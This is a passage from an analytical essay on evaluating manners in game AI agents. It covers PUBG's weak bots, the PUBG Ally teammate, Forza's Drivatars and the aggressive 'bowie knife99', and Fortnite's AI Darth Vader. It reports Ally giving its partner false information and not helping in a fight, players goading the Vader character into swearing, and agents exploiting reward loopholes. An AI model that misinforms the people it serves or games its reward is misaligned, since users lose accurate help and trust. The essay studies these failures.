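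Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, collected hundreds of judgments from people who compared videos of human and AI navigation. The judges could not tell the researchers' new agent from a person, though they could distinguish the baseline agents. The researchers then analysed the judges' explanations for what they took as signs of a human player. Such explanations can help designers correct odd movements, but they are less useful for etiquette, because a video of a character navigating to a goal shows little of how it treats others.

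The strength of a claim that judges "could not distinguish" an agent from a person also depends on how many judgments the researchers collected. If judges are right in 24 of 40 comparisons, or 60 per cent, they could be guessing. If they are right in 240 of 400, also 60 per cent, they almost certainly aren't. Too few judgments can make an agent seem indistinguishable from a person, and testing it on too few occasions can make it seem polite.

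### Do people want to play with it?

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with two agents without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed hand-written rules, while the other agent had learned by Other-Play, a variant of self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions so that an agent can cooperate with partners it has never met. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, rating it higher on nearly every question, including those about teamwork, trust and how well they understood its play. They generally had a poor opinion of the learned agent.

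This is good evidence against judging a partner by its score alone, but weaker evidence about etiquette. Players in Hanabi have little reason to take advantage of each other, and a partner can be frustrating just because its hints make no sense.

How much players like an agent also depends on its skill. Seong Jun-sik, who heads game AI research at the South Korean company Krafton, told journalists that players dislike bots that are too good (Kwak, 2026, *Krafton: "Users dislike AI bots that play too well"*). A team that uses ratings to learn about an agent's manners should therefore compare matches with similar results. It should also ask opponents and teammates separately, because a player may be delighted when the agent rams a rival out of the way, while the rival may not want to play with it again.

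The answers also depend on the wording of the question, as they do in preference comparisons. To check whether people would actually play with the agent again, the team can let them choose between another match with the same partner and a match with a new one.

### Measuring play style

A studio that advertises a cautious teammate has to check that it plays cautiously. A few statistics, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, can measure this, but they work for only one game and only for styles that somebody thought of. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) proposes a more general measure, which Lin's doctoral dissertation extends.

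The measure compares two collections of recorded play. A neural network first sorts game screens into a limited number of states, so that similar screens count as the same situation. For each state that occurs in both collections, the measure then compares how often each player chose each action. The average of these differences is the distance between the two styles. The average can weight all shared states equally or give more weight to those that occur more often.

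Suppose two agents play the invented shooter. In each of three states, they either fire or hold fire:

| State | Share of time | Agent A fires | Agent B fires | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy running | 69% | 90% | 88% | 0.02 |
| Enemy standing still | 30% | 95% | 85% | 0.10 |
| Enemy disconnected | 1% | 5% | 95% | 0.90 |

With several actions, the published method uses a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of choices into the other. With only two actions, the simple difference is enough to show the idea. If all states count equally, the distance is (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.34. If they count according to how often they occur, it is

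0.69 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.053

Agent A nearly always spares disconnected opponents and agent B nearly always shoots them. If both treated these opponents identically, the weighted distance would still be 0.044. The two agents therefore score as similar, and for most of the match they are. Weighting the states equally makes the difference in manners much more visible, but a real game has far more than three states, so one rare state would again have little influence.

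Sorting screens into states can hide the difference altogether. If the network treats a disconnected enemy and one that is standing still as the same state, the calculation mixes them. If a polite player avoids an awkward situation entirely, that situation never becomes a shared state. The later chapters of Lin's work on measurement go beyond shared states, but a team that cares about one norm will learn more by looking directly at the situations where it applies.

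### What PUBG's weak bots show

Studios have a strong commercial interest in a different measure, how much people play. In PUBG: Battlegrounds, dozens of players fight on one map until a single player or team is left. New players often died early and gave up, so in 2020 the developers added weak AI opponents to some matches. Zhechao Yang, Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu studied what happened next in *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026).

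George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. It compared the change in each player's habits after first meeting bots with the change over the same weeks among players who had not met any. It found that players who had met bots spent 49.3 per cent more time in the game each week and played 16.7 per cent more matches. Their time with friends rose by 27.7 per cent, and their matches with friends by 8.8 per cent.

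University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* (2026) describes the bots as slightly worse than the average player, but the study's online appendices suggest a larger gap. Bots eliminated opponents from an average distance of less than three metres, and 92.5 per cent of the players had managed a greater distance before the bots were introduced. Players knew a match might contain bots, but usually couldn't identify them until they looked at the records afterwards. The researchers think players therefore took easy wins as a sign that they were improving, and so became more confident about joining friends.

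The size of the effect is uncertain. Matches became shorter on average, so a 16.7 per cent rise in matches should not produce a 49.3 per cent rise in playing time. The mismatch probably arises because these percentages come from logarithms, which are undefined for weeks in which somebody played no matches. The usual fix is to add a small number before taking the logarithm, but the resulting percentage then depends on the units. Using a method that handles zeros better, the researchers found 78.1 per cent more matches and 82.9 per cent more matches with friends. The absolute increase was about one extra match every four weeks.

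It is also unclear whether the bots caused all of the increase in play with friends. Players can meet a bot only in a week when they play, so some increase in that week is automatic. The share of matches that players spent with friends was 33 percentage points higher in the week they first met a bot, but only 8 to 11 points higher in the following weeks. Players could also choose modes without bots, so those who never met one may have been different to begin with. The increase remained when the researchers matched similar players and tried several other methods, but they could not assign players to bots at random.

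The study doesn't show that the bots had good manners. Nobody counted breaches of etiquette or asked players whether the bots had treated them fairly, and the ten interviews dealt mostly with difficulty and confidence. A weak bot that shot disconnected players might have raised playing time just as much. The study shows that an opponent can be good for a game without being polite, perhaps partly because players can't tell it's a bot. Yang told George Mason University that wins may feel less valuable when the opponent is obviously an AI, so a studio that labels its bots out of honesty could lose some of the benefit.

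### PUBG Ally

In June 2026 Krafton tested a very different AI player, PUBG Ally, a teammate that talks to its human partner. Seong says the aim is to make a player people want to team up with rather than one that beats them. *How KRAFTON Built PUBG Ally* (NVIDIA, 2026) interviews two of the developers. A small language model takes the player's speech and text descriptions of the match as input and chooses what to say and do. It is too slow to handle movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat, so a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules for choosing actions, controls these.

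Because of this division, testers need to compare what Ally says it will do with what it does. If a player asks Ally to spare an opponent who has stopped fighting, the language model might produce a reply that agrees while the behaviour tree makes Ally open fire. Testers who read only the conversation would not see that Ally broke the norm.

Krafton's own reports are encouraging but vague. The developers told NVIDIA that people in user tests consistently valued Ally's responsiveness and sense of presence, but gave no figures. In July, chief executive Kim Chang-han told investors that players had responded well to Ally's quality and how fun it was, according to Moon (2026), in *Krafton: "PUBG Ally received a positive response"*. He also said that the company was considering whether it could make money from Ally.

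Reviewers were less impressed. A PCGamesN writer played with Ella, the character in the trial, and called the experience a disaster. Ella marked an enemy more than 200 metres away, then said there were no enemies in sight when the writer asked for help attacking. It also said a supply crate was gone when it was still there. An enemy then shot the writer in full view of Ella, and Ella only said that the writer was down. TechRadar (2026) was also unimpressed at the start of the trial.

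Ella may have done these things because it lacked the right information. The writer might have suspected a human teammate of bad faith, since teammates expect each other to give honest information and to help in a fight. The developers say Ella gets its facts from the game engine moments before it speaks, which is hard to reconcile with the missing crate unless the engine gave it only some of the facts. A test of teamwork should record what the agent could perceive at the time, to distinguish an agent that knew about an enemy and kept quiet from one that never detected the enemy, because these faults need different repairs.

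One bad session can't show how often Ally gives false information or leaves a partner without help. Krafton probably has enough data to find out, since it developed Ally through tens of thousands of matches in internet cafés, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*. Hyunseung Kim, the research lead, plans to discuss lessons from evaluation with real players on 10 November in his AI and Games Conference talk, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026). Figures on how often these failures occur would be more useful than another general statement that people liked Ally.

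### When the measures disagree

Human-likeness, likeability and keeping norms are separate qualities, and an agent can gain one at the expense of another. Suppose a team tests three racing agents and gets these results:

| Agent | Judges think it is human | Opponents would race it again | Breaches on real occasions | Needless yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of ordinary drivers | 48% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
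| Gives way to everyone | 20% | 85% | 0% | 90% |
| Races hard but leaves room | 35% | 70% | 1% | 8% |

The clone seems most human, partly because it fouls people about as often as they foul each other. The agent that gives way is the most popular and never breaks the norm, but it hardly competes. The third agent doesn't come first in any column, but it is the best choice for a team that wants fair and competitive racing.

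Averaging the four columns would hide this, and the result would depend on arbitrary weights. It makes more sense to first reject any agent that exceeds a set limit for breaches or needless yielding, then use the opponents' ratings to choose among the rest. The team can base those limits on how respected human drivers behave in the same staged scenes. Human-likeness needs a limit only if the game requires it, for example when an agent takes over for a disconnected player.

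## When the learned style is not the one designers wanted

A test can show that an agent breaks a norm without showing why, and a team needs to know the cause to choose a fix. The cause can be hard to find, as it was in Forza, Microsoft's series of racing games. Its AI drivers, called Drivatars, have learned to drive in several ways since 2005. Players complained about rude Drivatars when the system copied human driving, and they kept complaining after it stopped doing so.

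### Copying the players

The first Drivatars learned a player's racing lines with a Bayesian neural network, which treats what it learns as probabilities. According to Dexerto, the results stayed on the player's console until the Xbox One, when the learning moved to servers and a Drivatar could race in the games of its owner's friends. Microsoft's 2014 description, quoted in Manteomax's *What's a Drivatar?*, promised noticeable differences in style. It advertised as part of the fun that some Drivatars would brake early, others would brake late, and some "may even use your car to bounce off of in tight turns".

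Dan Greenawalt, the game director of Forza Motorsport 5 (2013), explained the method in an interview reposted by Operation Sports. His example was brake-checking, in which a driver brakes suddenly in front of a following car. If 300,000 of a million players do it, the system learns that people do it and where, without needing a definition of brake-checking. The system can therefore learn bad manners as easily as good ones.

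Turn 10, the studio behind the Motorsport games, knew that players would misbehave. In ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5's Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*, Greenawalt says the system did not record anyone driving backwards or doing doughnuts on the track. It did learn to cut corners, which he seemed happy with because fast drivers do it. He denied that Turn 10 had trained the Drivatars to ram people. He thought players usually got hit because they had cut in front of a Drivatar and slammed on the brakes. That is a reasonable defence for some collisions, but excluding doughnuts and backwards driving does not filter out a driver who shoves others aside while driving in the right direction.

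Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* (2023) recounts that earlier Forza games had few consequences for cutting corners or pushing people off the track, and that the Drivatars picked up enough of this behavior that players needed a "Limit Aggression" setting. Restraining the copies also made them less like their owners. In the forum thread *Drivatar tech and behavior*, one player complains that his nephew would ram him at the first chance, while the nephew's Drivatar has had all its "sharp edges" removed.

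### Taking the players out

For Forza Motorsport (2023), Turn 10 stopped copying players' driving, though cars still carried friends' liveries. Creative director Chris Esaki said the team had "ripped it all out" because anyone who drove "like a little hooligan" turned up in other people's races as an unsafe driver.

Turn 10 describes the new system's two parts in *AI opponents in Forza Motorsport*. A controller works the throttle, brake and steering, and a driving line gives it a path to follow. In a magazine interview carried by Readly (2023), Greenawalt said that machine learning trained the controller, while an optimiser, a program that searches for the best solution, made the lines. Wccftech (2023) reported 19 lines for each combination of track, car and weather. The previous game had only three, which developers added by hand, so its Drivatars can't have been pure copies of their owners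 either.

Turn 10 wanted the change to make the AI faster and less aggressive. The AI did become faster, by 13 seconds on one track in the studio's own comparison. But within months of the game's release, Turn 10 named "overly aggressive AI" as a top priority for early 2024, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Turn 10 addresses complaints about Forza Motorsport progression, AI and race regulations*. Players also complained that cars braked abruptly and stuck too closely to their lines. The worst trouble came at the first corner, where the whole field arrives together.

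These drivers had not learned from aggressive players, so imitation can't explain their aggression. Complaints alone don't show whether they were more or less polite than the earlier drivers, so removing the player data may still have helped.

Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) gives a more ordinary explanation. The studio had run thousands of simulated laps for each track layout and type of car to find a very fast line. In traffic, Drivatars often had to leave that line for another, and then they hit other cars, drove off the track or merged awkwardly on their way back. The studio fixed this by training them on several lines of traffic so that they could blend from one to another. It released the fix in May 2025, about 19 months after the game.

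On this account, much of what looked like aggression was clumsiness. To the driver who gets hit, someone who swerves because he can't hold a second line through the corner looks just like someone who swerves on purpose.

### The villain of Forza Horizon 6

Playground Games released the open-world racing game Forza Horizon 6 in May 2026. Within a week, a Drivatar called "bowie knife99" was famous. Gould's *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised by the plague* describes clips players posted of it chasing them through woods and landing on them from above. One player quoted in Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* lost a long scoring streak when bowie knife99 rammed him. On 25 May, Xbox's British account wished "everyone except bowie knife99" a happy bank holiday.

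Much of the press explained the driving as a copy of a real person's. ABP Live's *This Forza Horizon 6 AI Driver Has Already Crashed More Cars* (2026), relaying Kotaku, reported that the game records how people corner, brake and behave towards others, and concluded that it had learned this player's love of chaos. One popular theory was that the player was an influencer with early access. GameStar's *Forza Horizon 6 hat einen eigenen Superschurken* suggested the player might be an aggressive beta tester, but noted that the Xbox profile was private and nothing could be proved. Its writer ruled out a Playground developer because developers have a special icon beside their names.

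Others doubted there was any such player to copy. According to Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?*, the driver "seems to be" Playground's own creation, used to fill the grid when a player has too few friends. An unsigned summary at Game Industry Library goes further and describes the Drivatars in Horizon 6 as trained by reinforcement learning over tens of thousands of simulated laps, borrowing players' names and liveries but none of their driving.

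The summary is plausible because it fits what Turn 10 has published about Forza Motorsport. However, Horizon 6 comes from a different studio, Playground, and an unsigned summary is poor evidence of how Playground trained its drivers. The press accounts are no better supported, because they mostly repeat how Drivatars used to work.

Playground's own statements leave the question open. In *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026), Playground Games acknowledged on 22 May that its AI was sometimes too fast. It didn't mention aggression, although Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) reported that fans had complained of both. In June, Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) announced better difficulty balancing and a fix to how Drivatars behave at the start of a race. PC Gamer hoped in *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have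 quelled Bowie Knife99's rage* that the fix would mean fewer cars hit at the line. In July, Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026) listed changes to reduce "excessive AI collisions on corner entries". These changes apply to AI drivers in general, which suggests that at least some of the problem was not limited to one driver. They would make sense whether or not the drivers had learned from people.

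Bowie knife99 may also have driven no worse than the others but appeared more often. Suppose every Drivatar rams the player in 2 per cent of the races it enters. Over a million races, one that appears in half of them will ram people 10,000 times, and one that appears in one race in a thousand will do so 20 times. Players would remember only the first name. According to GAMES.GG, some players suspected that the game was favouring bowie knife99. If the game used it to fill empty places, it would appear very often. Once the name was famous, people also began to ram it on sight, which must have led to more collisions.

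Playground could test whether bowie knife99 makes contact more often than other Drivatars by comparing contacts per race at the same difficulty and in similar cars. If the usual rate is 2 per cent and bowie knife99's is 4 per cent, about 1,140 races with each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Swapping the names for a week would also show whether players are complaining because of the driving or the name. Only the studio can check whether the driving came from the account's owner, because that means comparing it with the owner's own races.

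### Whose name is on the car

The player behind the Drivatar Bowie knife99 may never have rammed anybody, and GAMES.GG points out that they might not know about any of this. Yet Lucas blames the player first and the Drivatar second in the headline *There's One Forza Horizon 6 Player Terrorizing The Entire Community Right Now*.

*What's in a name?* (2014) reports that players use carefully chosen character names as a lasting identity, which helps them keep up relationships across games and related sites. A bad reputation can follow such a name beyond the original game, and can even affect the player offline. City of Heroes players, angered by Twixt's own actions, tried to publish Twixt's real name and address.

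If a Drivatar uses only a player's name, the game misrepresents how that player drives. A faithful copy is fairer, but if its owner once rammed a few friends who enjoyed it, the copy will do the same to strangers. The owner can't stop it, apologise or explain. In the older games, owners at least earned credits when their Drivatars raced against other people, though they would probably be less happy with that arrangement if their Drivatar became widely mocked.

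A website for the shooter Arc Raiders raised a similar problem with human conduct. It let players use real player IDs to report others for betraying them. 404 Media's *Arc Raiders ‘Watchlist’ Names and Shames Backstabbing Players* (2025) reports that the site's creator switched to generated data after press coverage and called the site satire. A racing game studio could apply the same remedy by giving invented names to the AI drivers that fill the grid and using real names only among friends, who are less likely to judge a person's character by an AI's driving.

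The game could also ask permission before giving a player's name to an AI driver. Forza Horizon 5 took names from players' Microsoft accounts so that characters could greet them, and greeted some trans players by names they no longer used. Lucas's *After Forza Horizon 5's Deadname Scandal* reports that Horizon 6 asks players to confirm the name first. Lending a name to an AI driver is a much bigger step than agreeing to be greeted by it, so the game would need to ask about that separately and let players withdraw the name later. The drawback is some loss of familiarity, because a grid of invented names is less fun than a grid of people one knows.

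### Darth Vader learns nothing but swears anyway

An agent can also behave badly without having learned to do so from its players. In May 2025 Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to Fortnite, its battle royale shooter. Players who recruited Vader could talk to him. A Google language model generated his replies, and a voice model read them aloud in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with his family's permission. Players soon got him to swear and posted the clips, and Epic said it had fixed the problem within half an hour.

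Unlike Forza's Drivatars, the character wasn't trained on players' conduct. Players supplied the words in conversation, and the model, which is designed to generate fitting replies, produced responses to match. Removing bad players from the training data would have done nothing. Epic needed to restrict what the character could say, which is much quicker than retraining a driver. But blocking a word doesn't block every way of being offensive, and a stricter filter will also stop some harmless jokes. The incident also shows a limit of consent, because a family that lends an actor's voice to a character has hardly agreed to whatever strangers can make it say.

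### Finding the cause

The Forza team found two different causes for similar complaints, and other agents may misbehave for other reasons. An agent may faithfully copy people's bad manners or follow the norms of the wrong community. It may have found a loophole in its reward, or lost its manners when it was later trained to win. It may also have the opposite problem and be so polite that opponents exploit it.

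A good way to start is to run the same staged occasions with several groups. The team needs breach rates for the players in the training records, the players the agent will join, the agent just after cloning and the finished agent. These invented figures show what each cause might look like:

| Cause | Players in records | Players it will join | After cloning | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
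| Copied bad manners | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Another community's norms | 12% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Clumsiness, or a norm never learned | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| A loophole, or manners lost in later training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Politeness that opponents exploit | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Real results will be less clear-cut, and an agent can have more than one fault. An agent that never learned from human play, like the 2023 Drivatars, has no records or clone to test, so the team has to rely on the other checks.

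Clumsiness is worth ruling out first, because teaching manners won't cure it. A clumsy driver hits people whether or not it benefits, and also runs off the track and into other AI cars. The team can stage some corners where contact would win a place and others where it would lose one. If the agent makes contact equally often at both, it probably can't avoid doing so. If it makes contact mainly when it gains, it has either learned to break the norm or never learned to keep it. Clumsiness is fixed by practice in traffic, which came late in Forza's case.

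When people in the records break a norm as often as the agent does, the team should ask them what they think of the behaviour. An anonymous commenter under PlayGround.ru's *Playground Games обещает улучшить искусственный интеллект Forza Horizon 6* complains that Drivatars constantly ram him, then cheerfully admits that he does the same to them, but says he is allowed to because he is the player. An agent can copy bad manners from people who object to the same treatment, so their judgments are a better guide than their driving.

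Removing the worst drivers from the data works well if there are only a few of them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers tap a rival on 63 per cent of occasions and the other 900 on 3 per cent. The overall rate is 9 per cent, and leaving out the 100 lowers it to 3 per cent while removing a tenth of the data. If all 1,000 tap on 9 per cent of occasions, leaving drivers out does not lower the rate. Greenawalt's brake-checkers were 30 per cent of the players in his example, so leaving them out would discard a lot of driving. A team could instead condition the policy on whether a race was clean or dirty, so that it still learns car control from rude experts, but somebody has to label the races. Turn 10 avoided this work by dropping the players' driving altogether, but also gave up the variety of style that had been the point of Drivatars.

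If the people in the records see nothing wrong with the behaviour, the agent has probably learned another community's norms, and complaints will come mostly from some groups of players. Turn 10 took this risk when it fed Forza Motorsport 6, a circuit racing game, millions of data points from both Forza 5 and the open-world Forza Horizon 2, according to Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*. The Drivatars could adapt to the new game's physics, but a shove that players accept as fun in a street festival race may be unwelcome on a circuit. There's no evidence that this mixture caused the ramming. Designers can fix the problem by recording the group that the agent will join, or by labelling each race with its source. A small community may not supply enough races, and its members may have to put up with a worse driver until it does.

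Loopholes and lost manners look alike in the table because both appear during training for reward. The team can distinguish them by checking the reward the agent received each time it broke the norm. Suppose the reward includes a penalty for unfair contact. If the training log shows the penalty on only one of ten unfair taps, the agent has found a loophole. If it shows the penalty on all ten, the penalty is too small to deter the agent. If the reward contains nothing about contact, the agent learned its good manners only from cloning, and training to win has undone them.

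Closing a loophole usually requires a broader penalty, or new human judgments if the reward is a learned model. Sophy's designers found that a broad penalty can make an agent timid if the penalty is too large. If the agent had better manners earlier in training, the team can test versions saved along the way. Suppose the version from the first day wins 40 per cent of its races and breaks the norm on 2 per cent of occasions, the second day's wins 48 per cent and breaks it on 3 per cent, and the third day's wins 50 per cent and breaks it on 12 per cent. Going back to the second day's version lowers the win rate by only two points. If no saved version wins often enough while breaking the norm rarely enough, the team can train again and keep the agent much closer to human play.

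Players can exploit an agent's politeness without the designers noticing, because nobody complains about being treated too well. The sign is that the agent's results get worse against regular opponents, who have learned its habits, but stay the same against newcomers. Greenawalt's players tested something similar when they cut in front of a Drivatar and braked, but the Drivatar hit them. If testers can bully the agent more easily than they can bully people, the team can train it to hold its ground, though it may then push back too hard. Training it only against bullies may make it keep away from everyone, as the Sophy team's trial with aggressive opponents showed.

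It is best to make one fix at a time and rerun all the tests after each. If Turn 10 had reduced aggression and improved the driving lines in the same update, nobody could have told which change helped.

### Who decides which style is right

Plenty of people wanted bowie knife99, although diagnosing its style as a problem assumes that the style is unwanted. Gould thought the mayhem had united the players and shown how much fun characters can be when they have a personality, even an evil one. The Windows Central writer hoped that Playground would make the other Drivatars easier but leave this one alone. 80 Level's *Aggressive NPC Driver Terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 Players* called bowie knife99 proof that games need more such characters. PC Gamer's preview *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff* begged Turn 10 not to tone down the clumsy drivers of 2023, because the writer loved watching their mistakes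 and crashes.

Players' behaviour supports this view up to a point. Some gave up their chance of winning to run bowie knife99 off the road, and they seem to have enjoyed it. But the memes leave out players who had to repeat a race several times and then switched the game off. The fun may also have depended on there being only one villain rather than a grid of eleven.

Opinions change within a studio too. In 2013 Greenawalt described fast Drivatars as cleaner drivers who cut corners more, and was pleased that they had learned to do it "appropriately". By 2023 critics counted corner-cutting among the old system's bad habits, while Wccftech praised the new drivers for using the whole track up to the kerb. Good driving becomes cheating at some point between the kerb and the grass, but designers can't find that point from the training data.

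There is a strong case for letting someone who races only against AI decide how aggressively it drives, since nobody else gets rammed. A setting like "Limit Aggression" is a simple way to do this. In a race with several people, an aggressive AI driver that one player enjoys can spoil the race for another, so the group or whoever set up the race should choose, and the game should show the choice before anyone joins. The studio still has to choose the default, which matters a great deal because many players will never change it. It also has to decide how aggressive the AI is in beginners' first races, before they know the setting exists.

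Even if many players enjoy the villain, that doesn't give the studio permission to use somebody's name for it. Playground could satisfy both the players and the name's owner by keeping the driving style and inventing a name.

Harrison-Lord (2026) reports in *Forza Horizon and Forza Motorsport development teams merged, ending Turn 10 Studios* that the two Forza studios, Turn 10 and Playground, formally merged in September 2026. The merged studio could still reasonably want clean drivers for circuit racing and a few aggressive ones for the open road.
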